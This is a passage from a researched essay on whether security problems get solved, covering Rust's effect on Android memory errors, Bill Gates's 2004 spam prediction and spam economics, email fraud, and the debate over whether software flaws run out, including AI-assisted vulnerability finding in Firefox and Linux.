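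Vander Stoep, who works on Android security, estimates that Rust code has more than 1,000 times fewer memory-safety vulnerabilities per line than Android's C and C++ code. He counted one in about five million lines of Rust, against a historical rate of about 1,000 per million lines in the older languages. The comparison favours Rust because its code is newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws. If they had found only a tenth of them, Rust would still have about 500 times fewer.

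That one vulnerability was a buffer overflow in unsafe Rust code that handled images. Google fixed it before release, and one of Android's older protections would have stopped attackers from exploiting it. Bae (2026), in *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust*, reports that Microsoft researchers used AI tools to find memory errors in Rust's own core and standard libraries. Some of these errors could affect programs with no unsafe code of their own. Rust's guarantee depends on the unsafe code underneath being correct, much as the seL4 proofs depend on the hardware.

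A phone without memory errors can still have other vulnerabilities. *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) describes one that let attackers run code on a phone without any action by its owner. *Google Fixes Android Video Decoder and IMS Flaws That Could Allow RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports two more among 85 flaws fixed in December. The totals of over 200 and 85 include every kind of flaw, so they are not comparable with the memory errors in the table.

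### Why it is enough to write new code safely

Memory errors in Android fell even though Google did not rewrite it. In 2022 only about a fifth of the new code in C, C++ or Rust was in Rust, and two years later most of Android's total code was still in unsafe languages. Using Rust for new code still helped because most memory errors are in new or recently changed code. People keep finding and fixing the errors in older code, so a line that has been in use for years is less likely to contain one.

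If each flaw has the same chance of discovery and repair every year, the share left after *t* years is

share left = e^(−t/L)

where *e* is about 2.718 and *L* is the average time a flaw survives. Google used 2.5 years for *L* in a simulation based on its own projects. After five years the share left is e^(−2), or 13.5 per cent, so five-year-old code has 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. A larger study of open-source programs found slower decay, which gives a difference of 3.4 times.

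If programmers add 400 memory errors a year to a program and each error lasts 2.5 years on average, the program will have about 1,000 at any time, because repairs keep pace with new errors. The next table shows what happens if the programmers start writing all or half of their new code in a memory-safe language and change old code only to repair it.

| Years after the change | Errors left if all new code is safe | Errors left if half of it is safe |
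|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2.5 | 368 | 684 |
| 5 | 135 | 568 |
| 10 | 18 | 509 |

If only some new code is safe, the number of errors settles at 500 because programmers keep adding new ones. If all new code is safe, the number keeps falling towards zero, and the program comes closer to having the fixed stock of flaws that Garfinkel and Dafoe assumed in their model. Rewriting old code first would be a poor use of effort because the newest code has the most errors.

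One weakness of the formula is that its survival times come only from flaws that somebody eventually found. Code that nobody examines doesn't become safer with age, and may contain errors that AI tools will now uncover. Repairs help only the people who install them, so a phone that no longer gets updates keeps its flaws however safe the new code is.

Safer code also saved time. Vander Stoep found that Android's programmers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes, and that reviews of Rust changes took about 25 per cent less time. He compared changes of similar size by Google programmers, many of whom used both languages, although Rust may have been used for easier tasks. A company that saves time this way needs no penalty to make it adopt a safer language.

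### From a known cure to a common one

How long each cure took depends on when people could first reasonably use it, and on what counts as widespread.

| | SQL injection | Memory errors |
|---|---|---|
| Public description of the flaw | 1998 | 1972 |
| Cure available | 1997 in Java, 2004 in MySQL | early 1960s in some languages, 2015 for operating systems (Rust) |
| Cure widespread | roughly 2021 to 2025, in tested web applications | 2022 in new Android code, not yet across the industry |
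| Delay | about 17 to 28 years | 7 years for Android, over 60 and counting for the industry |

Android's seven years look quick by comparison, mostly because one company decided how its programmers would write new code. SQL injection declined only after thousands of teams had changed their habits or adopted a framework that prevented the flaw for them. The Windows firewall and PHP's safer configuration worked within about three years, because in each case one supplier could change the default for everyone who installed the new version. The number of people who have to act therefore seems to matter more than how well the cure works. A fix by design will probably take a decade or two to spread if every programmer has to choose it, and a few years if one supplier can turn it on.

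None of these predictions had a deadline. Graham warned in 2007 that SQL injection was a great risk to many websites, and attacks did prove possible, frequent and harmful. The claim that parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection has been testable in MySQL since 2004, and CISA and the FBI repeated it in 2024. It has held for programs that use these queries throughout. For the web as a whole, the claim had largely held on frequency by December 2026, but SQL injection was still possible and still caused harm.

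In 1998, Cowan and colleagues claimed that StackGuard virtually eliminates buffer overflow vulnerabilities. Buffer overflow attacks remained possible and harmful, and the claim held only partly for their frequency, as they came to take more effort. In 2022, Google predicted that memory errors in Android would continue to fall. Their number was much lower by 2024, despite a slight rise in 2023, and their share of Android vulnerabilities was still falling in 2025. Attacks that exploit these errors are still possible, and it is unknown how much the decline has reduced their frequency or the harm they do.

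## Spam: the promise of a solution by 2006

Email lets anyone write to any address for almost nothing, so a seller of fake medicine can use it as easily as a bank can. Because spam, or unsolicited bulk email, doesn't depend on a programming mistake that could be patched, many reformers tried to raise the cost of sending a message.

On 23 January 2004 Bill Gates, the chairman of Microsoft, told an audience at the World Economic Forum in Davos: "Two years from now, spam will be solved." According to CBS News' *Gates*, he described three methods:

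- Senders would have to solve a puzzle that only a human could handle.
- The sender's computer would have to solve a mathematical puzzle for each message. This would be easy for someone who sent a few messages and too expensive for someone who sent millions.
- People would set a price for mail from strangers, which they would waive for a long-lost relative and collect from a spammer.

Gates expected the charge to become the main method in the long run. He also mentioned filters, according to the Irish Examiner's *Gates predicts an end to spam*. Microsoft's spokesman, quoted in Datamation's *Gates predicts death of spam*, was more cautious and expected spam to fall to "a very manageable level" within a couple of years.

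### Why the three methods failed

The human puzzles would have blocked a lot of legitimate mail. An airline that sends a million booking confirmations can't have someone solve a puzzle for each one. Prince (2009), in *Bill Gates' Spam Solution Prediction Rings Hollow*, quotes the analyst Chenxi Wang as saying that large commercial senders had the power to reject the idea. Spammers also learned to get past such puzzles with software or by recruiting people to solve them.

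Charging for mail would require finding the sender and making them pay. Wang pointed out that nobody could track down spammers, who typically sent their messages through botnets, networks of computers they had taken over with malware. The bill might have gone to the owner of an infected computer instead. In CRN's *Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target*, Scott Chasin of the email security company MX Logic added that payments would first need a reliable way to prove who had sent a message. Microsoft and Yahoo had each developed one, but neither was widely accepted by January 2006. Google and Yahoo did not begin to require such proof from all bulk senders until 2024. It proves only which domain a message came from, and a spammer can register a new domain for a few dollars.

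The mathematical puzzle, known as proof of work, looked more practical because nobody had to collect money. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor had proposed it in 1992. In the best-known version, Hashcash, the sender's computer combines the recipient's address, the time and a number, and runs them through a scrambling function. It keeps changing the number until the output starts with enough zeros. Finding an output with 20 binary zeros at the start takes about a million attempts on average (2^20), while the recipient can check the answer in one.

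In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, Laurie and Clayton (2004) calculated how hard the puzzle would need to be. They estimated that people received 25 billion legitimate emails and 47 billion spam emails a day in mid-2004. The average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, excluding mailing lists.

They first assumed that spammers bought their own computers. Spammers had once charged advertisers 0.1 cents per message, and the price might return to that level if spam became scarce. To make spamming unprofitable at that price, the puzzle would have to limit each computer to 2,000 messages a day, or one every 43 seconds.

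Laurie and Clayton thought it more realistic that spammers would use stolen computers. If spammers controlled a million of these, reducing spam to 1 per cent of legitimate mail would require a much stricter limit:

1% × 25 billion ÷ 1 million = 250 messages per computer per day, or one every 346 seconds

Making computers solve a puzzle before sending each message would have limited them to only about four times what the average honest computer sent, and many honest people send far more than the average. The number of messages per hour matters most, because spammers' computers can work on puzzles all day, while many people switch on their computers just before sending their mail. Laurie and Clayton checked the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider and found that the puzzles would have hindered between 5 and 13 per cent of them, depending on how hard the puzzles were.

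The assumption of a million hijacked computers was reasonable. In October 2005, Dutch police broke up a botnet of 1.5 million, according to the London Review of Books. Dwork herself later agreed that hijacked computers made the method unusable, according to CircleID, a website about internet infrastructure.

### How filters learned to recognise spam

What protected most people was the filter. A statistical filter, often called a Bayesian filter, learns from messages that users have already labelled as spam or legitimate. It works out how much more often each word appears in one kind than in the other, and multiplies these ratios:

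odds of spam = starting odds × (share of spam with the word ÷ share of legitimate mail with the word), repeated for each word

Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the starting odds are 1 to 1, and a message contains the three words below. The percentages are invented.

| Word | Share of spam with it | Share of legitimate mail with it | Odds of spam after this word |
|---|---|---|---|
| pharmacy | 20% | 1% | 20 to 1 |
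| discount | 30% | 5% | 120 to 1 |
| Tuesday | 2% | 10% | 24 to 1 |

After two words, the probability of spam is 120 ÷ 121, or 99.2 per cent. The word "Tuesday" lowers it to 96 per cent. Like antivirus software, the filter has to avoid false alarms, so it might block only messages above 99 per cent. This one would then get through. Spammers noticed this and padded their advertisements with ordinary words. But once users mark enough of those messages as spam, "Tuesday" no longer helps the spammer much. Filters also check technical details such as the address of the sending computer, as *The proof of work spam filter* explains.

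A large mail provider has an advantage against spammers because it sees many copies of each message. Suppose a spammer writes to ten million of a provider's users, and one in a thousand reports the message. After the first 100,000 copies, the provider has about 100 reports and can keep the other 99 per cent out of inboxes. A company with 50 employees might receive five copies and no reports. Providers can also set traps. By early 2005 Microsoft had more than 100,000 Hotmail accounts that existed only to attract spam, according to InternetNews' *Gates Wants to Can Spam — Fast*. These defences clearly fit Healey's argument for measures that protect many users through a single effort.

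The amount of spam kept growing. It made up about 60 per cent of email when Gates spoke, according to figures in Datamation. Five years later Microsoft put the share at 97 per cent, as Cluley noted in *Microsoft admits Bill Gates was wrong*. That is an increase from about 1.5 spam messages for every legitimate one to about 32. The filters were partly responsible, since spammers can make up for blocked messages by sending more.

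### What spammers earned

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured how often spam led to a sale. The researchers infiltrated the Storm botnet and changed the links in some of the spam it was already sending, so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the spammers' online pharmacy. The copy recorded attempts to buy but took no money or card details. The campaign ran for 26 days.

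| Stage | Number | Share of addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses the botnet wrote to | 347.6 million | 100% |
| Messages that mail servers accepted | about 82.7 million | 23.8% |
| Visits to the pharmacy | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempts to buy | 28 | 0.000008% |

That is one sale for every 12.4 million messages. The 28 purchases would have brought in $2,731.88, or about $8 per million messages. Hiring someone to send a million cost just under $80 at the time, so Kanich and colleagues suspected that Storm's operators were advertising for themselves, on computers that cost them almost nothing. They estimated that the whole botnet's pharmacy spam might bring in $3.5 million a year, but warned that the estimate rested on a few sales from one campaign. An IBM researcher had claimed that Storm's spam earned "millions and millions of dollars every day".

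These figures weaken part of the case against proof of work. Laurie and Clayton had assumed about one sale per 33,000 messages, a rate hundreds of times higher than Storm's. They put the cost of running a purchased computer at up to $1 a day. If a puzzle took one second, such a computer could send at most 86,400 messages a day and would earn about 68 cents from a campaign like Storm's. An easy puzzle would therefore have stopped spammers who paid for their computers, but not a botnet, because a million stolen computers needed to send only 47,000 messages each per day to produce all the world's spam in 2004.

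The researchers also had the botnet send spam to their own test accounts. Fewer than one pharmacy message in 10,000 reached the inbox at Gmail or Yahoo, and none did at Hotmail. A commercial filter at the researchers' university let through about one in 760. That filter was on a slightly lenient setting, and the figures come from a single campaign, but the gap is consistent with large providers having an advantage.

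### Cutting off hosts and banks

In November 2008, internet companies disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting firm whose customers controlled several large botnets. Spam worldwide fell by more than half almost overnight. Within three months it was back to about 80 per cent of its earlier level, according to Prince, because spammers can rent new servers cheaply and quickly.

Some of the same researchers then looked for a part of the business that was harder to replace. Savage (2013) describes their project, Click Trajectories, and the industry it studied. Spammers were mostly independent contractors who earned commissions from sales programmes, which handled the payments and deliveries. One programme kept only 16.3 per cent of its revenue as profit, so even a modest rise in costs could take away much of that profit.

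The Click Trajectories team bought goods from spammers' shops and traced which banks received the money. Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, handled the payments for 95 per cent of the products that spam advertised. A spammer could buy a new domain in minutes, but a new bank account took days or weeks, and few banks wanted such customers. *Click Trajectories* suggested that American banks refuse to pay the banks that served spammers. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) warned against expecting this to end spam, since spammers had recovered from major setbacks before.

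Brand owners tried a version of this idea by making test purchases of counterfeit goods and complaining to the card networks, which put pressure on the banks. Damon McCoy and colleagues reported in 2012 that many sellers lost their accounts and some sales programmes shut down. Cisco estimated that daily spam fell from 379 billion messages in August 2010 to 124 billion in November 2011. The action against payments was only part of the reason. A large pharmacy programme also closed under pressure from Russian police, and Microsoft helped shut down Rustock, one of the largest botnets.

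### Two verdicts on Gates

When the two years were up, CRN asked several experts whether the prediction had come true. Chasin said it had not, and that filters "deal with the symptom of spam, and not the cure". Graham Cluley, of the security company Sophos, called the prediction "extraordinarily optimistic". Both worked for companies that sold protection against spam. The analyst Maurene Caplan Grey disagreed, saying that spam "has been solved", because filters had made it manageable even though it would never disappear. She was much more worried about messages that carried malware or tricked people into giving away personal details.

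Whether Gates was right depends on what "solving" means, as Duncan observed in *Update on Microsoft's Spam Solution Promise*. He was clearly wrong about the methods he favoured, but early by his spokesman's standard of reducing spam to a manageable level. The blog post *Bill Gates was right about spam* (2008) reported that Gmail had caught 19,326 spam messages in 30 days without missing any or blocking real mail. It added that Microsoft's own program had marked the blogger's messages as junk.

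Later figures support Grey's view of ordinary spam. Spam made up 45 per cent of email traffic in 2025, according to the security company Kaspersky (2026), which put the share at about 85 per cent in 2009. Google says Gmail blocks more than 99.9 per cent of spam, phishing and malware. If Kaspersky's 2025 figure and Google's applied to the same inbox, its owner would see about one spam message for every 1,200 legitimate ones. The best commercial filters of 2003 let through about 70 times as much spam, according to test results that Laurie and Clayton cite. However, Google reported its own figure, which can't include spam that neither its filter nor its users recognised.

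### The fraud that filters miss

Criminals can still make a lot of money from the few messages that get through. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as someone the victim already does business with and asks for a payment. In March 2025, an elderly buyer in Missouri who was about to complete a property purchase received an email, apparently from the title company, with instructions for sending more than $1.3 million to what was in fact a fraudulent account. Such a message may contain no link, attachment or suspicious word, and it may come from a real account that the criminal has broken into. Often only one copy is sent, so the email provider gets no early reports from other users.

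The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts reported losses from this fraud at $3.05 billion in 2025, or about $123,000 per complaint. Reported losses were $2.95 billion in 2023 and about $246 million in 2015. Better reporting may explain some of the rise since 2015.

Phishing, in which criminals impersonate a trusted organisation to steal passwords or money, can cause more harm even as it becomes less frequent. Between 2023 and 2025, complaints to the FBI about phishing and similar impersonation, including by text message and phone call, fell from 298,878 to 191,561, while reported losses rose from $19 million to $216 million. The number of fake websites counted by the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry body, barely changed, from 3.76 million in 2024 to 3.8 million in 2025 (*Phishing Activity Trends Report*). It then rose by 10 per cent between the first and second quarters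 of 2026 (APWG, 2026).

As with spam, the payment is a good place to stop the fraud. A month after the Missouri case, a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. The FBI had already arranged for the account to be frozen, so the banks could recall the money.

### Spam written by AI

AI removes an old warning sign of spam, clumsy language. Researchers at Columbia University and the security company Barracuda estimated that AI wrote 51 per cent of the spam Barracuda detected in April 2025, but only 14 per cent of business email compromise messages. These estimates depend on the accuracy of a detector they trained on mail from before ChatGPT's release, which they could assume people had written. Both shares are probably higher now.

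So far, there is little sign that AI has overwhelmed spam filters. Spam's share of email was slightly lower in 2025 than in 2024, though Kaspersky found 15 per cent more malicious and unwanted attachments. This makes sense, because spammers could produce endless variations of a message before AI, and filters can still block a well-written advertisement if they detect that it comes from a hijacked computer.

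AI is more likely to help with fraud aimed at one person. Researching a company and writing a convincing request for payment used to take a criminal's time, which limited the number of victims. A criminal who can automate this work could send millions of messages, each written for its reader. The FBI counted complaints involving AI for the first time in 2025, and recorded 22,364 with losses of $893 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. These figures cover every kind of internet crime, including those that use cloned voices, and many victims can't tell whether a criminal used AI. One year of data also can't show a trend.

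Gates predicted in January 2004 that spam would be solved by January 2006. At the deadline, only people with good filters saw little spam, and it could still get through and do harm. By December 2026 most users saw little spam, but it could still reach them, and email fraud was costing victims billions of dollars a year. Gates also predicted, without a deadline, that charging strangers to send email would become the main defence, which has not happened. Grey claimed in 2006 that filters had made spam manageable, and they have kept it infrequent for most users. Grey did not say that spam would become impossible, and correctly expected the harm to come from fraud and malware.

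## Whether software flaws run out: from the 2004 dispute to Firefox in 2026

A spammer can always write another message, but a program contains a limited number of flaws, so people who keep finding and fixing them might eventually run out. Specialists have argued since at least 2001 about whether this happens in practice. The answer affects how defenders should spend their money, because finding and fixing one flaw achieves little if attackers can easily find another.

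### Paddy, Brian and a million bugs

The best-known argument that attackers have the advantage is a calculation in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) by Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist (a different Anderson, James, wrote the 1972 Air Force study). In the paper's hypothetical example, Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer, and Brian's job is to find the flaws before Paddy does.

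Anderson supposed that a large program such as Windows 2000 has a million bugs, and that each takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy has a day job and can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments, so he can test for 10 million hours a year.

If there are a million bugs, a tester finds one every 1,000 hours. After a year Paddy has found one bug and Brian, who does 10,000 times as much work, has found 10,000. That is 1 per cent of the total, so there is a 99 per cent chance that Brian has missed Paddy's bug. To find 99 per cent of the bugs he would need about 4.6 billion hours, or 460 years at his present pace. Anderson's article gives Brian 100,000 bugs and a 10 per cent chance of having found Paddy's, but that would take ten times as many hours. The error makes Anderson's argument look weaker than it is.

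Anderson considered three ways out:

- Perhaps only 1 per cent of the bugs affect security. Paddy then needs 100 times as many hours for each useful one, so he recruits friends or trades with other attackers, and still does far less work than Brian.
- One change might remove many bugs together, as when a new compiler stops a whole class of memory errors.
- Designers could make the part that enforces security small enough for people to find all its bugs, which was the idea behind the security kernel. Anderson doubted that the big software companies would do this, because it would make life harder for the programmers whose applications they wanted to attract.

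He concluded that "attack is simply easier than defense" and that even an attacker with modest resources could break anything large and complex. His arithmetic is sound, but he assumed that all bugs are equally hard to find. Testers tend to find the easy ones first, so the chance that Brian's 10,000 bugs include Paddy's would be higher than 1 per cent.

### Rescorla's case against looking

Three years later a security consultant, Eric Rescorla, questioned whether defenders should be searching at all. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), considered a well-meaning researcher who is the first person to find a flaw. If she reports it, the maker publishes a patch, and attackers learn about the flaw and use it against everyone who hasn't installed the patch. If she keeps quiet, no harm follows unless an attacker finds the same flaw. In that case there is a period of secret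 attacks, then someone notices, and the public phase follows anyway. Reporting the flaw therefore reduces the expected harm only if

chance of rediscovery × (secret harm + public harm) > public harm

Suppose the secret attacks would cost $1 million and the public ones $10 million. Reporting the flaw costs $10 million for certain. Staying silent costs, on average, $11 million multiplied by the chance that an attacker finds the flaw, so reporting is better only if that chance is above 91 per cent. Rescorla thought the secret phase was usually smaller than the public one, because widespread attacks soon attract attention.

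The chance of rediscovery depends on how many flaws there are. If a program has 20, the next person to search it may well find the same one, but if it has a million, as in Anderson's example, this will almost never happen. Rescorla therefore tried to measure whether the supply was shrinking, using a standard model from engineering:

flaws found per month = N × b × e^(−bt)

Here *N* is the number of flaws at the start, *b* is the rate at which people find each remaining flaw, and *t* is the time in months since the flaws entered the program. The supply decays like the old memory errors in Google's simulation of Android, and *b* is 1 divided by a flaw's average lifetime. Rescorla fitted the curve to all his data and got an *N* of 1,521 and an average lifetime of 48.6 months, so *b* is about 2 per cent a month.

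| Time since the flaws entered the program | Found per month | Not yet found |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 1,521 |
| 1 year | 24 | 1,188 |
| 5 years | 9 | 443 |
| 10 years | 3 | 129 |

On this curve the supply halves every 2.8 years. Rescorla did not trust the curve and regarded it as the best case for people who believed in depletion. His records covered flaws found between 1997 and 2002. A program released in 2000 can't have a five-year-old flaw in 2002, so old flaws look rarer in the records than they are.

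When he corrected for this, most of the decline disappeared. He looked at one version each of Windows NT, Solaris, FreeBSD and Red Hat Linux, and found no significant fall in the discovery rate for any. He also grouped flaws by the year they first appeared, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Serious flaws didn't run out any faster than minor ones.

Rescorla concluded that the discovery rate might be constant, which would make the supply of flaws practically endless and reporting them a mistake. He argued that delaying a flaw's discovery by several years has some value even if people would eventually find every flaw, just as a debt due in four years is a lighter burden than one due today. He suggested putting somewhat less effort into finding flaws and more into getting patches installed. He accepted that automatic updates would strengthen the case for reporting,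 because fewer people would be exposed once a flaw became public.

Rescorla's failure to find a trend is only weak evidence that there wasn't one. The four programs had between 39 and 111 recorded flaws each, and the counts varied so much from quarter to quarter that a substantial decline could have gone undetected. He wrote that his data were in bad shape and that a better set might show effects his could not.

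### Seven and a half years of OpenBSD

Ozment and Schechter, two researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, collected better data for *Milk or Wine* (2006). They studied OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers had long put security first, reasoning that if even this system showed no improvement, others were unlikely to. Rescorla's database often omitted older versions of a program that had the same flaw, so it didn't reliably show when flaws had first appeared. Ozment and Schechter dated each flaw by working through OpenBSD's source code by hand.

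They found 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005. Of these, 87 had been there from the start of the study, in version 2.3, mainly because so much of the old code was still in use. At least 61 per cent of the lines in the last version they studied had not changed since 1998.

People reported 58 of the original flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second half, a statistically significant fall. Rescorla's simple curve didn't fit these data, but one of the seven models that Ozment and Schechter tried did. On that model, the expected wait for the next original flaw grew from about 20 days to about 42, and people had found 67.6 per cent of the original flaws by the end, leaving roughly 42 undiscovered. Half of the original flaws that people found took at least 2.6 years to find.

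This is the best evidence from the period that flaws can run out. Later studies of other open-source programs, which Google used for its Android work, also found that old code has fewer flaws per line. But Ozment and Schechter pointed out that nobody had recorded how many people were searching OpenBSD, for how long, or how skilled they were. If half the searchers had lost interest in 2002, discoveries would have fallen even with just as many flaws left to find. The researchers also counted closely related flaws as one, which may have made the decline look steeper.

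Since then, AI models have also begun to find flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that an attacker could use to crash a machine over the internet. The flaw dates from around the time the study began. One such discovery is consistent with an estimate of 42 remaining flaws. But the estimate extrapolates from the flaws that people found with the methods of 1998 to 2005, so neither the 67.6 per cent nor the remainder includes flaws that those methods would never have uncovered.

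### Mozilla's claim that defects are finite

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, made the strongest claim that defenders can run out of flaws to fix. Firefox is a hard test of that claim because it has millions of users and decades of code, and teams have spent years fuzzing it, which means feeding it huge numbers of odd inputs to see what makes it crash.

The work began with an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks, as Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it had fixed in all of 2025. The model was much worse at turning flaws into attacks. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and only in a test version of the browser that lacked some of its usual protections.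 Ben Asher and colleagues wrote that this gap favoured defenders for the moment but was unlikely to last.

In April Mozilla released Firefox 150 with fixes for 271 vulnerabilities it had found with Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively". It closed by predicting that "the defects are finite" and that defenders are becoming able to find them all.

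According to Mozilla, neither browser makers nor attackers had been winning until then. Nobody expected to remove every flaw, so browser makers tried to make attacks too expensive for anyone except governments. Automatic tools could find some flaws, but others took an expert months of reading code. This favoured attackers, who could spend those months on a single flaw while defenders had to worry about all of them. Once a machine can find every flaw an expert can, defenders can search the whole program cheaply, and attackers gain much less from spending months on one flaw.

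For flaws to run out, the machine has to find every kind, and there must be no others that only a better machine could find. Mozilla had found no type or complexity of flaw that people could find and Mythos Preview couldn't. On the second condition, it had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher would have missed. It expected this to continue because programmers had built Firefox in separate parts that people could understand.

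The main danger, according to a footnote to the announcement, is that as AI writes more code, programs may grow beyond what people can understand, and their flaws may become more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve. Mozilla therefore wants critical software to stay understandable to humans.

Every program has a finite number of defects, Anderson's million bugs included, so finiteness doesn't settle much. It matters more whether defenders can find defects faster than programmers add new ones, and before attackers find them. Mozilla's evidence on the second point also concerns one model in one season, and later results suggest that better models do find more. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026) reports that in one run the company's cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber, confirmed 948 flaws in Linux and wrote patches for them. Each flaw would have let someone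 with ordinary access to a machine take full control of it. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), GPT-6 Cyber exploited 948 of the 1,724 flaws it reproduced, while an earlier OpenAI model exploited only 166 with the same set-up. Linux and Firefox are different targets, but Ben Asher and colleagues were evidently right that models would soon get better at writing attacks.

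### If both sides search faster

Anderson's example helps to show the win that Mozilla has in mind and what its argument depends on. If AI let Brian do 500 times as much testing, or 5 billion hours a year, he would find more than 99 per cent of the million bugs within a year, almost certainly including Paddy's single bug.

But Paddy may get the same tools. The next table shows how many bugs Paddy would then know about that Brian had not yet found, if both started on the same day.

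| Time since both started | At the speeds of 2001 | With both 500 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 0.2 | 37 |
| 1 year | 1 | 3 |
| 2 years | 2 | 0.05 |

At the old search speeds, Paddy's position slowly improves for decades. At the new speeds, he does far better than before for about a year, and then Brian's search leaves Paddy with almost nothing. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, too, more searching helps the attacker first and the defender later. The outcome also depends on who starts first. If Brian has a one-year head start, Paddy never has more than about a quarter of a bug. Mozilla had a head start because it got Mythos Preview before the public did.

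The table makes three generous assumptions: Brian fixes every bug as soon as he finds it, every user gets the fix immediately, and nobody adds new bugs. Mozilla comes closer than most to meeting the first. More than 100 people contributed code to its effort, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. A volunteer who maintains a small software library may have nobody to help with 50 reports.

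The same article contains evidence for Anderson's second way out, a single change that removes many flaws. Outside researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by altering templates that other parts of the browser relied on. Mozilla locked those templates by default instead of repairing each case separately. When its engineers later read the records of the AI's searches, they saw that it had tried this route many times and always failed.

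### Counting Firefox's flaws

If flaws are running out, the number of fixes should eventually fall. The published numbers since April are hard to compare because each counts something different.

| Period or release | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Each month of 2025 | 20 to 30 | all security fixes |
| February and March 2026 | 60 to 70 a month | all security fixes |
| April 2026 | 423 | all security fixes |
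| Firefox 150, April 2026 | 271 | flaws found with Mythos Preview |
| Firefox 150, April 2026 | over 40 | entries in the public list of flaws |
| Firefox 159, October 2026 | 167 | entries in the public list of flaws |

SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* reported that the public list for Firefox 150 had just over 40 entries, only three of them credited to Claude, and suggested that many of the 271 flaws might therefore be less serious. Mozilla later explained that it had bundled the flaws its own staff found, so that three entries covered 316 flaws, including the 271. The three entries credited to Claude were different ones, for separate discoveries. Mozilla had rated 180 of the 271 as high-severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low.

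A high rating doesn't mean an attacker could take over the browser with that flaw alone. Mozilla gives the rating to certain kinds of crash without checking whether anyone could exploit them, because it would rather spend the time finding more flaws. An attacker usually has to combine several flaws, for example one to take control of a web page's process and another to escape the sandbox around it.

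Firefox 159 came out on 27 October with 167 fixes. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) ("Latest browser version Firefox 159 released") lists 108 as high-severity, 52 as moderate and 7 as low, with none in the top category. By then Mozilla had stopped bundling flaws and was publishing a separate entry for each one, as Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, so the change from 271 to 167 doesn't show a decline, nor does the change from about 40 to 167 show a sharp rise. They add that such counts are not a reliable measure of security, since software makers don't have to list the flaws they find themselves.

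Mozilla had also started to release new versions more often, and OpenNET's *Релиз Firefox 159* (2026) ("Firefox 159 release") gives the new interval as two weeks. If Firefox 159 was typical, Mozilla was fixing about 360 flaws a month in the autumn, somewhat fewer than the 423 in April but more than ten times the 2025 rate. One release is not enough to establish a trend, but there is no sign yet that the flaws are close to running out. Mozilla wrote in May that it had not reached the end of them and was still scanning only selected parts of the code.

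On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber and reported that the model had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox. The company also showed that 30 known flaws were worse than people had thought. By 7 November Mozilla had begun sending out fixes, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

These 81 flaws probably overlap with the 167, so adding the two numbers would count some twice. Bot Mutiny cites a report that Mozilla credited OpenAI in its notes on Firefox 159, a week before OpenAI's announcement. TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) credits OpenAI's tools with all 167, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's figure of 81. There is no public count of how many of the 81 were fixed in that release.

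Either way, they bear on Mozilla's claim, because another company's model found 81 serious flaws after Mozilla had been searching with Mythos Preview for months. Outside researchers had also kept finding flaws, and Mozilla (2026) credits several people with high-severity ones in its June notes on Firefox 152. Some of these flaws may be in code that Mozilla wrote after April, or in parts it had not yet scanned. If most turn out to be many years old and in code that Mythos Preview had already examined, the first search was much less complete than Mozilla's optimism suggested. Age alone wouldn't be surprising, since two of the April flaws were 15 and 20 years old.

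### Patches as a guide for attackers

Patches also help attackers, as Chauvin pointed out. In 2004 Rescorla could cite only persistent rumours that attackers studied patches to find the flaws they fixed. In 2008 David Brumley and colleagues showed that software could do this automatically, producing working attacks on five Microsoft programs within minutes from the patches alone. Real attackers have also become much faster at using newly disclosed flaws, according to Google's figures.

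Anyone can read Firefox's source code, so Mozilla cannot hide its repairs completely. It normally keeps the detailed reports private for several months to protect people who are slow to update, though it published a small sample in May because other software makers urgently needed to see what AI could find. Most copies of Firefox update themselves, but 423 fixes in a month increase the risk to companies that block automatic updates and to products that contain an old copy of the code.

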